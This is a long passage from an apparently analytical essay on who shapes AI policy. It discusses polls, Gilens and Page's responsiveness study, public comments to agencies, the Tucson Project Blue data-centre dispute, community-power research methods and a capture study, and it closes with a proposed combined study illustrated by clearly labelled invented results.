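MediaPost's *Poll* (2026) covers a survey for Harvard's Center for American Political Studies in which 74 percent of voters wanted a bipartisan government agency to regulate AI. The word "bipartisan" may have won over some people who distrust whichever party is in charge. Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026) reports that 64 percent held that view in a poll by AP-NORC, a partnership between the Associated Press and a research centre in Chicago. Eight in ten wanted the government to prioritise protecting American workers and keeping AI under human control, according to Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing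 too fast* (2026). Few people would oppose either goal when the question mentions no trade-offs.

These answers give legislators little guidance on frontier AI policy. People worried about fake videos, a lost job, a higher electricity bill or a model that helps with weapons can all say yes to "more regulation" and mean different things. A senator who backs a disclosure rule and one who wants the government to approve every advanced model before release can both claim the support of two-thirds of the public. Navigator came closer to a practical choice when it asked whom people trusted to regulate AI. They most trusted independent experts outside government and the industry. That seems to favour outside audits, but it doesn't settle whether a company should be allowed to choose its own auditor.

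How much people care also matters. Navigator Research found that Americans increasingly wanted the president and Congress to make AI a priority, though they still put it behind inflation and the economy. In a hypothetical state, 66 of every 100 voters want more regulation and 12 want less, but only two of the 66 and one of the 12 would change their vote over it. Despite the 54-point margin in opinion, a candidate who supports regulation would gain a net one vote in a hundred. That could decide a close race, but it gives a senator with a safe seat little reason to change her mind.

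Data centres may influence more votes because they affect particular places. *Ahead of the Midterms, Most Americans Want More Regulation of AI* (Millman, 2026), published the day before the election, reported that most Americans wanted more regulation of both AI and data centres, and that people in both parties distrusted the big technology companies.

### Do policies follow preferences?

Researchers can also compare what people say they want with what governments then do. Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page did this for 1,779 survey questions in *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014). The questions came from national surveys between 1981 and 2002, and each asked whether people favoured a specific policy change. For each question, Gilens and Page estimated support among people in the middle of the income distribution and among people at the 90th percentile, an income of about $146,000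 a year in 2012. They also identified which powerful lobbies and industries were for or against the change, and whether the government adopted it within four years.

They then fitted an equation of this form:

Y = a + b₁C + b₂E + b₃G + error

Y is 1 if the government adopted the change and 0 if it didn't. C is support among average citizens, E is support among affluent citizens, and G is the balance of interest groups. Gilens and Page put all three measures on a scale from 0 to 1, so each b is the change in the predicted chance of adoption when that measure goes from its lowest value to its highest and the others stay the same.

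| Measure | Estimated effect on its own | Estimated effect with all three included |
|---|---|---|
| Average citizens | 0.64 | 0.03 |
| Affluent citizens | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| Interest groups | 0.59 | 0.56 |

Gilens and Page found that average citizens' preferences seem to have a large effect on policy when considered alone, but almost none once the equation includes the preferences of the affluent. They concluded that ordinary Americans often get the policies they want, but mainly because richer people want them too. The full equation explains only about 7 percent of the variation in outcomes, so the many readers who took the study as proof that the United States is an oligarchy went further than the evidence supports.

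The main criticism is that the two groups of citizens usually agree. Across the 1,779 questions, the correlation between their preferences was 0.78, so the equation has to separate their effects using the minority of cases in which they differ. *When Do the Rich Win?* (2017), by Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien, found that majorities of the middle-income and affluent groups disagreed on only 185 questions, about one in ten. The affluent got their way on 53 percent of them and the middle group on 47 percent, a split that could easily come from chance with so few cases.

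The criticism weakens the claim that the rich always win, but it doesn't show that the average citizen has influence. A count of wins can't separate influence from agreement, and it ignores how strongly each group felt, which the equation takes into account.

Nobody appears to have published a version of this study for AI policy. It would need several hundred poll questions about specific proposals, asked before each decision, with answers broken down by income. One question might ask about a 72-hour deadline for reporting safety incidents. Researchers would also have to code where developers, investors, safety groups and civil society groups stood on each proposal. With a four-year window, they couldn't settle the outcome of a 2025 proposal until 2029. Most of the available polls ask whether people want more regulation in general, so their results can't be matched to a particular bill.

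Even a hundred good questions might be too few, because they would yield only about ten disagreements if average and affluent people disagreed as rarely as they did in the 2014 data. Income may also be the wrong way to group people. A dentist at the 90th percentile has little in common with a founder of Andreessen Horowitz, and her views on AI may be close to those of her patients. It would probably be more useful to compare people who own shares in AI companies, or work for them, with everyone else. State legislatures offer more cases than Congress, and researchers could estimate opinion in each state from national polls, but they would still need pollsters to ask about particular provisions.

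### Comments to federal agencies

People can tell regulators their views directly rather than rely on politicians to guess them. When a US agency proposes a rule, it must generally publish the proposal, invite comments from anyone and consider them before it decides. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva et al., 2026) examines comments submitted this way to test whether well-funded companies gain an advantage by sending regulators large amounts of technical material, a concern known as "information capture".

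Tran and colleagues searched federal records for dockets about AI, the public files that agencies open for a proposed rule or a request for information. They kept 40 dockets, from ten agencies, that had led to some kind of official response. These had attracted 13,698 comments, of which 2,664 remained after they discarded short comments, duplicates and unreadable files. They used a language model to extract every source that commenters cited, checked the model's accuracy against documents they had annotated by hand, and compared types of commenter while holding comment length constant.

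In comments of the same length submitted to the agencies, universities, civil society groups, government bodies and trade associations cited 1.7 to 2.4 times as many sources as businesses did. Universities cited research articles at about eight times the business rate, while companies relied mostly on websites. Individuals cited the fewest sources, 38 percent fewer than businesses. Self-citation was common in every group, but 38 of the 779 commenters in that analysis accounted for more than half of it. Those 38 included universities and civil society groups as well as companies.

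The comments that Tran and colleagues discarded matter more for understanding the broad public than the ones they kept. They dropped 10,452 comments, 76 percent of the total, for being less than two pages long. Individuals had written at least 8,327 of these, and most of the others were form letters. The cut is reasonable in a study of evidence, since earlier research had found that short comments rarely contain any and that mass campaigns have little measurable effect on final rules. But in some of the form letters, people said that they worked in animation, that AI companies had trained models on their work without permission or payment, and that this threatened their jobs. These are clear preferences with reasons behind them, and they don't need citations. An agency has to consider such letters but doesn't have to count them as votes.

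Tran and colleagues couldn't measure whether the comments changed anything, because many of the dockets had not led to a rule. In earlier research they review, which covered 854 federal rules issued between 2017 and 2023, about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text. Other studies they review found that businesses have more influence on final rules than other commenters. If both findings hold for AI, companies can get their way without being cited the most. They can also reach officials through lobbying and testimony, which most individual commenters cannot.

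### Letting AI agents speak for people

Some researchers think AI could make it practical to consult many more people. *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026) describes AI agents that each interview a person about a policy question and then argue for that person's views in a discussion with other agents. Another program drafts a policy and revises it after each round. All of the paper's researchers are affiliated with Google DeepMind, so a developer is exploring how to gather public input on rules that might bind it.

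In the first trials, simulated people wanted rules for large groups of cooperating AI agents, and they agreed so quickly that every discussion ended at the earliest possible point. Anthis and colleagues therefore switched to a task that forces a choice by having the group divide a budget between four priorities. For privacy, for example, these were consent for the use of personal data, limits on government surveillance, collecting less data, and personal ownership of data.

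They defined an agent's influence by how close the group's final budget came to the one wanted by the person it represented. Suppose that person wants to divide the money 40, 30, 20 and 10, and the group settles on 30, 30, 25 and 15. The gaps are 10, 0, 5 and 5, which add up to 20. Subtracting half of that from 100 gives a similarity of 90.

Across 5,947 simulated discussions, agents had more influence when they spoke later or when their instructions told them to write longer messages, cooperate less or state their preferences in numbers. Agents running on Claude Opus 5 did better than those on the other four models, and agents on Mistral Large did worse. Telling an agent to be more analytical made no significant difference. These results reproduce familiar inequalities on a small scale, since a person who knows how to instruct an agent, or can pay for a better one, gets more of what they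 want for reasons unrelated to the merits of their view. In a later experiment, 80 percent of participants were moderately or extremely worried that people could manipulate the system.

That experiment involved 746 Americans, recruited online to match the population on age, gender, race and party. Each went through three processes in random order. In one, they personally joined a discussion with four AI agents. In another, an agent represented them, and in the third, a single AI model interviewed them and wrote the policy alone. They rated their satisfaction at 7.6, 6.9 and 6.1 out of 10, in that order. Anthis and colleagues report that representation by an agent closed 68 percent of the gap in satisfaction between the single model and direct discussion, and 82 percent of the gap in perceived fairness.

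The 68 percent comes from one of the study's three measures of satisfaction. The agents closed only about 58 percent of the gap when participants compared the processes side by side, and about 40 percent on ratings given during the discussions. No participant talked to another human participant, so the experiment can't show how agents compare with an ordinary public meeting. When asked to imagine one, participants split evenly between agents and a discussion with other people.

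Participants also changed their own budgets slightly more after speaking for themselves (15.4 percentage points on average) than after an agent spoke for them (13.9). Walker wrote that older theorists of democracy valued participation mainly because it taught citizens something, and people who send an agent in their place miss some of that learning.

The larger limit is that no government or company had agreed to follow the budgets. Anthis and colleagues measured whether people felt fairly represented, not whether they had power. A developer could hold such discussions with millions of people and still write whatever policy it liked.

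### Project Blue

Residents usually have much more direct access to officials when a company wants to build a data centre near them. Project Blue is a data-centre campus in the desert outside Tucson, Arizona, with a planned investment of $3.6 billion. On 17 June 2025 the supervisors of Pima County, which owned the 290-acre site, voted 3–2 to sell it to the developer Beale Infrastructure, according to Pima County's *Supervisors approve billion-dollar development deal with data center provider* (2025). Non-disclosure agreements had kept many details from the public. AZ Luminaria, a local news site, learned from an internal county memo that Amazon was likely to operate the campus and that the county had promised to keep the company's role secret for five years.

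The plan was for Tucson to annex the land for Project Blue, which would have tied the project to the city's water utility. After weeks of protest, the city council voted unanimously against annexation on 6 August 2025. The council's motions, recorded in City of Tucson's *Motions Adopted Under Aug. 6, 2025, Study Session Item 8/Project Blue* (2025), ended negotiations immediately and began work on rules for large water users and data centres. AZ Luminaria (2025) reported that the vote effectively shut the project down.

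Three weeks later, Beale said it was still committed to the county site and was talking to Tucson Electric Power, the local utility (AZ Luminaria, 2025). The county's contract allowed the sale to go ahead without annexation once a 180-day review period ended in December.

| Date | Who decided | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 17 June 2025 | County supervisors, 3–2 | Sell the site to Beale |
| 6 August 2025 | Tucson city council, unanimous | Refuse to annex it |
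| 3 December 2025 | State utility regulator, 4–1 | Approve the electricity contract |
| 16 December 2025 | County supervisors, 3–2 | Accept Beale's commitments on water, energy and donations |
| 24 December 2025 | County and developer | Complete the sale |

The Arizona Corporation Commission, the state regulator, heard two hours of testimony, mostly against the contract, according to the Arizona Daily Star. The opponents had come to argue about whether to build the campus, but the commission considered only the terms on which the campus would get power. The commission (2025) said the type of project had no bearing on its decision. One commissioner pointed out that the county had already approved the zoning and that the utility had to serve any customer. Another argued that a refusal would have left the developer on existing rates, without the contract's protections for other customers. The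 one member who voted no supported data centres but thought those protections were too weak.

Growth-coalition theory, which also fits Atlanta's urban renewal, explains much of this. Domhoff writes in *Power at the Local Level* that these coalitions promise jobs to defend their plans against neighbourhoods and environmentalists, and that construction unions are often their junior partners. In Tucson the local chamber of commerce backed the project, according to KGUN 9's *The Chamber of Southern Arizona backs $3.6 billion Project Blue data center*, and union members filled the county's meetings. Scott (2025), as chair of the county board, defended the deal in *Chair Scott's Statement Regarding Binding Memorandum of Agreement Houghton Data Center Project* by citing more than 3,000 construction jobs, 180 permanent ones and $58.8 million in county tax revenue over ten years.

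The theory fits the county better than the city. Domhoff says that people with an interest in growth are the most over-represented group on city councils, yet Tucson's council voted unanimously against the largest such project the area had seen. His theory better explains what happened next, because he stresses that places compete for investment. In January 2026 the nearby town of Marana rezoned about 600 acres for another Beale data centre (AZ Luminaria 2026). Its mayor said the town could not be one that "ignores opportunities". The only council member absent from the vote belonged to a family that owned part of the land.

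The opponents did change the project. Scott said the original plan used far more water because it relied on the city's system, while the later design recirculates small amounts. The December agreement limits the site's water use to needs such as bathrooms and kitchens, according to AZ Luminaria (2025). Cooling with air often takes more electricity, however. One supervisor who voted against the agreement called it a "press release with an exit door". The county also restricted secrecy agreements after the uproar. Arizona's attorney general has challenged the electricity contract in court (Arizona Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Mayes Appeals Arizona Corporation Commission's Approval*). But construction is under way, and Beale could finish the first phase by the end of 2028, according to *Project Blue aims for 2028 finish as data center proposals multiply* (Kunichoff, 2026).

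### A site and a rule on models

Tucson is a poor guide to frontier AI policy because residents near a proposed data centre have stronger reasons to organise, and a better chance of getting officials to listen, than people affected by rules on AI models. The residents can picture the noise, the water use and the electricity bills, and the officials who decide on the site hold meetings a short drive away. A rule on how developers test a model affects everybody slightly, and legislators settle its wording in a distant capital, with lobbyists who know the subject far better than most voters do.

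Local opponents can also win less. A city can keep a data centre out, but the company can look for another government with power over the same land, as Beale did, or for another town. Marana approved a data centre five months after Tucson refused one. By contrast, a rule that covers every model sold in the European Union applies wherever the computers are. Domhoff similarly argues that local growth moves jobs from place to place without adding to the national total. Local refusals would affect the most capable models only if enough places refused at once to leave developers short of computing power.

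## Whether the method decides the answer

Who appears to shape AI policy depends on how researchers study it. When editors and experts name influential people, they mostly pick executives at AI companies, but a count of who started or blocked the six decisions of 2024 to 2026 consists mostly of politicians. Whether developers mostly won or mostly lost on those decisions also depends on how the researcher scored them. Researchers who studied American cities had the same problem in the 1960s, once they had enough studies to compare.

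### Walton's review

In *Substance and Artifact* (1966), the sociologist John Walton reviewed 33 studies covering 55 communities to find out whether their findings reflected the communities themselves or how researchers had studied them. He sorted the power structures into four types. A pyramidal structure has one cohesive group of leaders at the top, and a factional one has at least two lasting groups that compete. In a coalitional structure, alliances change with the issue, and an amorphous one has no lasting pattern.

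Researchers who asked about reputations tended to find elites, and researchers who traced decisions tended to find pluralism. Merelman accepted this result in 1968 while defending the pluralists, even though it made their conclusions look partly like a product of their method.

Walton's 33 studies were only a small part of the literature. Given and Mitchell mention a count of more than 559 studies of community power. A single label also leaves out much about a town. New Haven's label, for example, would depend on the year, since Dahl thought its pattern of leadership had changed after 1953.

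### Training, assumptions or towns

Walton's explanation, as Rice quotes it, was that a researcher's discipline tends to determine the method, which in turn tends to determine the resulting picture of power. Each camp accused the other of something similar. Rice takes a summary of the exchange from L. Vaughn Blankenship, who compared the methods. Pluralists could say that the elitists had talked mostly to businessmen and asked questions that limited how many leaders anyone could name. Elitists could answer that people who study processes and ignore structures will naturally find no structure.

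Merelman thought most users of the reputational method started from elitist premises and most users of the decisional method from pluralist ones. If so, the method may affect the findings less than Walton's pattern suggests, because researchers may choose the method that suits what they already believe. Domhoff, for example, expected business to dominate New Haven and still thought so after tracing the city's decisions on urban renewal.

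Training can't explain some exceptions either. Clarence Stone was a political scientist who traced decisions, yet his study of Atlanta supported Hunter. Merelman cites *The Rulers and the Ruled* (1964), by Robert Agger, Daniel Goldrich and Bert Swanson, as a reminder that neither method always leads to its usual conclusion.

The towns may also have differed. *Community structure and leadership structure*, a comparison of 39 communities, found that leadership was less centralised in larger ones, though population and similar traits were poor predictors overall. If sociologists tended to pick smaller towns, some of the elites they found would have been real. But Merelman wrote that differences between the places only partly explained Walton's result. Size can't explain the most famous contrast, since Hunter's Atlanta had about twice as many people as Dahl's New Haven.

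### Several methods in one town

A researcher who uses more than one method in the same town can rule out differences between towns as the reason for different results. Blankenship did this in two small communities in New York State and found "considerable overlap" between the people with a reputation for power and those who took part in decisions, much as Jennings had in Atlanta. Given and Mitchell compared reputations with the posts people held in a town they call Riverview. Six people received at least four nominations each from the 18 people interviewed, and all six held a post in a local bank, a local company or the hospital.

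Dallas is the best-known case of the methods agreeing. Carol Estes Thometz interviewed the city's leaders in 1961 and published her study as *The Decision-Makers* (1963). According to Who Rules America, Domhoff's website, the reputational, positional and decisional methods all led to the same conclusion there. Pluralists replied that Dallas and Atlanta were unique and kept citing New Haven. Their reply would have been more convincing if they had said beforehand which cities were typical. New Haven itself was hardly typical, since it received many times the average urban renewal money per resident.

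Thometz had found seven men at the top. When D Magazine (1974) interviewed 15 of the city's leading figures, it reported that only two of the seven were still there. Two had died, three had lost influence, and seven other men had joined the remaining two. The magazine also presented most of the 15 as leaders, so they were largely judging one another. The turnover doesn't refute Thometz, because a group can replace its members and keep its power. But nobody could tell from three methods agreeing about 1961 whether the same men would still be in charge a decade later.

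Researchers who agreed on the leaders' names still argued about what to call them as a group. Rice quotes Robert Presthus, who thought that sociologists had found monopoly and called it elitism, while political scientists had found oligopoly, a market with only a few sellers, and given it the more flattering name of pluralism. Rice concludes that the long debate was about something fairly insignificant, which seems too strong. A few competing sellers usually give customers a better deal than a single seller would, and a few leaders competing for votes may do the same for voters.

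### Counting capture in the news

Research on AI companies has a similar problem. Birhane and colleagues set out to map how large AI companies capture regulation. Seven experts met weekly for ten months to discuss news reports about AI rules and drew on research about the tobacco, oil and drug industries. They arrived at 27 mechanisms in five categories.

| Category | Mechanisms | Examples |
|---|---|---|
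| Direct influence on policy | 4 | Lobbying, private meetings with regulators |
| Conflicting involvement | 3 | Officials taking company jobs or owning shares in companies they oversee |
| Market influence | 4 | Setting standards through industry groups |
| Elusion of law | 6 | Ignoring or misreading existing laws, retaliating against whistleblowers |
| Epistemic and discourse influence | 10 | Paying for research, playing down risks, officials repeating industry arguments |

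The team then looked for these mechanisms in 100 news articles. They drew 25 at random from a collection the experts had already made. The other 75 were Reuters articles published around three international AI summits and the negotiations over the EU's AI Act. Two people coded each article separately and then settled their differences by discussion. They found 249 instances of the mechanisms and labeled 11 articles "No capture", all from Reuters.

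Before the discussions, the two coders had chosen exactly the same mechanisms for 21 of the 100 articles. They shared at least one mechanism on another 44 and none on the remaining 35. The team used the discussions to correct plain mistakes and clarify some definitions, and it dropped any label that one coder still thought the evidence didn't support. The figure of 249 still depends a good deal on how this team resolved its disagreements, and another team might have arrived at a very different number.

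The choice of articles affected the results even more. Lobbying appeared in 40 percent of the articles from the experts' collection and in 3 percent of those from Reuters. For the "revolving door" between government and industry, the figures were 24 percent and 5 percent. The experts had collected articles on regulation and capture, so unsurprisingly every one contained some capture. The Reuters sample is fairer, and 64 of its 75 articles (85 percent) still contained at least one mechanism.

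It is hard to see what in a Reuters article could have counted against capture. Coders could choose "No capture" only if none of the 27 mechanisms applied, and the list includes lobbying and public complaints about unfair rules, which companies do whether they win or lose. An article on the Senate's 99–1 vote against the moratorium on state AI laws would count as an instance of capture if it mentioned the companies' lobbying, even though the companies lost. The coding form had no field for the outcome or for what the companies' opponents did. If lobbying preceded eight of ten weak laws and eight of ten strict ones, a researcher could not use it to predict whether a law would be weak or strict, but this method would record 16 instances of capture.

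Birhane and colleagues write that they did not try to measure how much capture occurs and that their results don't show whether the mechanisms affect regulation. Yet they urge policymakers to treat capture as an emergency, which their catalogue can't justify without evidence about outcomes. A second set of coders could supply some of that evidence by recording, for the same articles, whether the final rule moved towards what the companies had asked for and which other groups had lobbied.

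The study is better evidence of how companies try to exercise influence. Elusion of law was the most frequent category apart from attempts to shape public debate. A researcher who stops following a bill once the governor signs it will miss a company that later ignores the law or interprets it in its own favor. The team also found ten cases of people moving between government and industry, six in the United States, three in Britain and one in France. In four of the ten, officials kept a financial stake in a company while in office.

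Nearly half of the articles contained an argument justifying the companies' conduct. The most common, in 16 of the 100, was that regulation stifles innovation. Wei and colleagues' interviewees had also put arguments of this kind near the top of their lists. The agreement carries some weight because the two studies used different evidence, but they were not fully independent, since Birhane and colleagues had read Wei and colleagues' work while building their list.

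### The methods side by side

The same mismatch between evidence and conclusion can occur with any of the three methods. The table lists the error to watch for in each method and the candidates that method tends to favour or miss in AI policy.

| Method | Input | Output | Typical error | Tends to favour | Tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reputational | Answers from informed people | Names ranked by votes | Mistaking fame for influence | Well-known developers | Quiet officials and broad publics |
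| Positional | Lists of posts and their holders | A map of ties | Mistaking access for control | Developers and funders with many board seats | Junior staff and broad publics |
| Decisional | Records of contested decisions | Who started, blocked or won each one | Ignoring issues that never reach a decision | Governments, whose members sign and sponsor laws | Funders, and choices made inside companies |

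The decisional method can detect the influence of broad publics, but only if the researcher asks what officials expected voters to do. Funders appear most powerful when researchers map ties and least powerful when they study decisions, because a donor who helped elect a senator need not say anything when the senator votes.

### A combined study

Frey (1971), a political scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who had learned from both camps, complained in *Comment* that neither side would grant the other much and that their quarrel was getting in the way of research. D Magazine describes a later study of Dallas and other Sun Belt cities, by a researcher named Crupi, that combined the two camps' methods. Crupi traced who started, fought, won and lost the critical issues in each city, and used a computer to compare the membership of scores of boards.

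For AI, a combined study could go as follows:

1. Pick one government and one period, such as the US Congress from January 2027 to January 2029. A researcher who expects an elite and one who expects pluralism agree on the issue areas, the definitions and the meaning of each possible result before they collect anything.
2. Ask separate panels from developers, government and civil society who has the most influence in each issue area, without showing them a list. Publish each panel's votes separately.
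3. List the holders of top posts on a fixed date and work out their ties, including large payments from funders. Decide beforehand whether former posts count.
4. Collect every proposal on frontier AI from the first six months and draw 20 at random. Record at once what the developers, funders, officials and poll respondents want from each, before anyone knows how it will end. When the period is over, score each proposal both by whether it passed and by how its text changed.
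5. Take the people who appear on both of the first two lists as the supposed elite, and check how often they agreed and how often they won.

The researchers name the group before they know who won, which matters because Dahl's test requires a well-defined group. Drawing the proposals at random also keeps them from choosing disputes they remember for one side's dramatic victory.

A random draw of proposals still leaves out ideas that nobody proposed. Frey suggests studying these nondecisions in two phases. The researcher first works out who could be expected to press an issue, then looks for whatever stopped them. For example, OpenAI publicly asked for licensing of powerful models in 2023, so a researcher could reasonably have expected members of Congress to take up the idea. The researcher would then ask their staff whether anyone had drafted a bill and, if so, why it went no further.

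Frey also warned that reconstructing decisions takes so much time and skilled labour that researchers usually manage only a few. Public bill texts make the work easier than it was in New Haven, but 20 proposals would still be a lot for a small team. A team that could study only ten would do better to draw them at random than to pick the ten most famous.

The two researchers might agree in advance to read the results like this:

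| Question | Supports the elite view | Supports the pluralist view |
|---|---|---|
| Do the first two lists overlap? | They share at least half their names | They share few names |
| Do the people on both lists agree? | They take the same side on at least three-quarters of the proposals | They are often on opposite sides |
| Do they win when others object? | They win at least three-quarters overall and at least half in every issue area | They win 60 percent or less, or lose most disputes in some issue area |
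| Whose issues never come up? | Mostly issues that they opposed | Issues that they wanted as often as issues that they opposed |

A win rate between 60 and 75 percent would support neither theory. The cut-offs are arbitrary, like Hunter's 40 names, but the researchers can't change them afterwards to make the results fit one.

### One invented result

Suppose the study produced the lists below. All the people and numbers are invented. Each list names six of the 60 people who work on federal AI policy. The last column shows who most often started or blocked a proposal successfully.

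| Person (invented) | Most votes from panels | Most ties | Most successes in decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House adviser | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Chief executive of a developer | Yes | Yes | – |
| Investor behind a super PAC | Yes | Yes | – |
| Senator with an AI bill | Yes | – | Yes |
| House member with an AI bill | Yes | – | Yes |
| Chief executive of a second developer | Yes | – | – |
| Retired general on a developer's board | – | Yes | – |
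| Foundation director | – | Yes | – |
| Think-tank president | – | Yes | – |
| Head of a federal agency | – | – | Yes |
| Committee staff member | – | – | Yes |
| Lobbyist for a safety group | – | – | Yes |

Two lists of six names drawn at random from 60 people would share 6 × 6 ÷ 60, or 0.6 names on average. The panels' list shares three names with the map of ties and three with the record of decisions, well above chance. The map and the record share only the White House adviser. A researcher who used only the panels would report that two chief executives and an investor were among the most powerful people in AI policy, while one who used only the decisions would not have come across them.

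The supposed elite consists of the adviser, the first chief executive and the investor. They make up half of each of the first two lists, so the elite view passes its first test. It also passes the second, because the three took the same side on 15 of the 20 proposals, exactly three-quarters. Other people objected on 12 of those 15, and the three won seven of the 12 disputes, or 58 percent. They won seven of eight on testing and disclosure but lost all four on whether federal law should override state law. By the agreed rules, the disputes support the pluralist view.

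The result is less firm than it looks because it rests on only 12 disputes. A group that wins three-quarters of its disputes in the long run would still win seven or fewer out of 12 about one time in six by chance. If it had won 23 of 40, also 58 percent, chance would be a poor explanation, because such a group would do that badly only about one time in a hundred.

If four of the seven wins were bills that the group opposed and that died without a vote, they may not be evidence of power, because most bills die that way. The researchers could compare them with similar bills on which the group took no position. If eight in ten of those also died, the group's opposition probably made little difference.

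Someone who believes in an AI elite might object that winning seven of eight on testing and disclosure is what counts, because that area matters far more than the fight over state law. That could be right, but the objection is only worth making if that person ranked the two issue areas that way at the first step, before any of the 20 proposals came to a vote.
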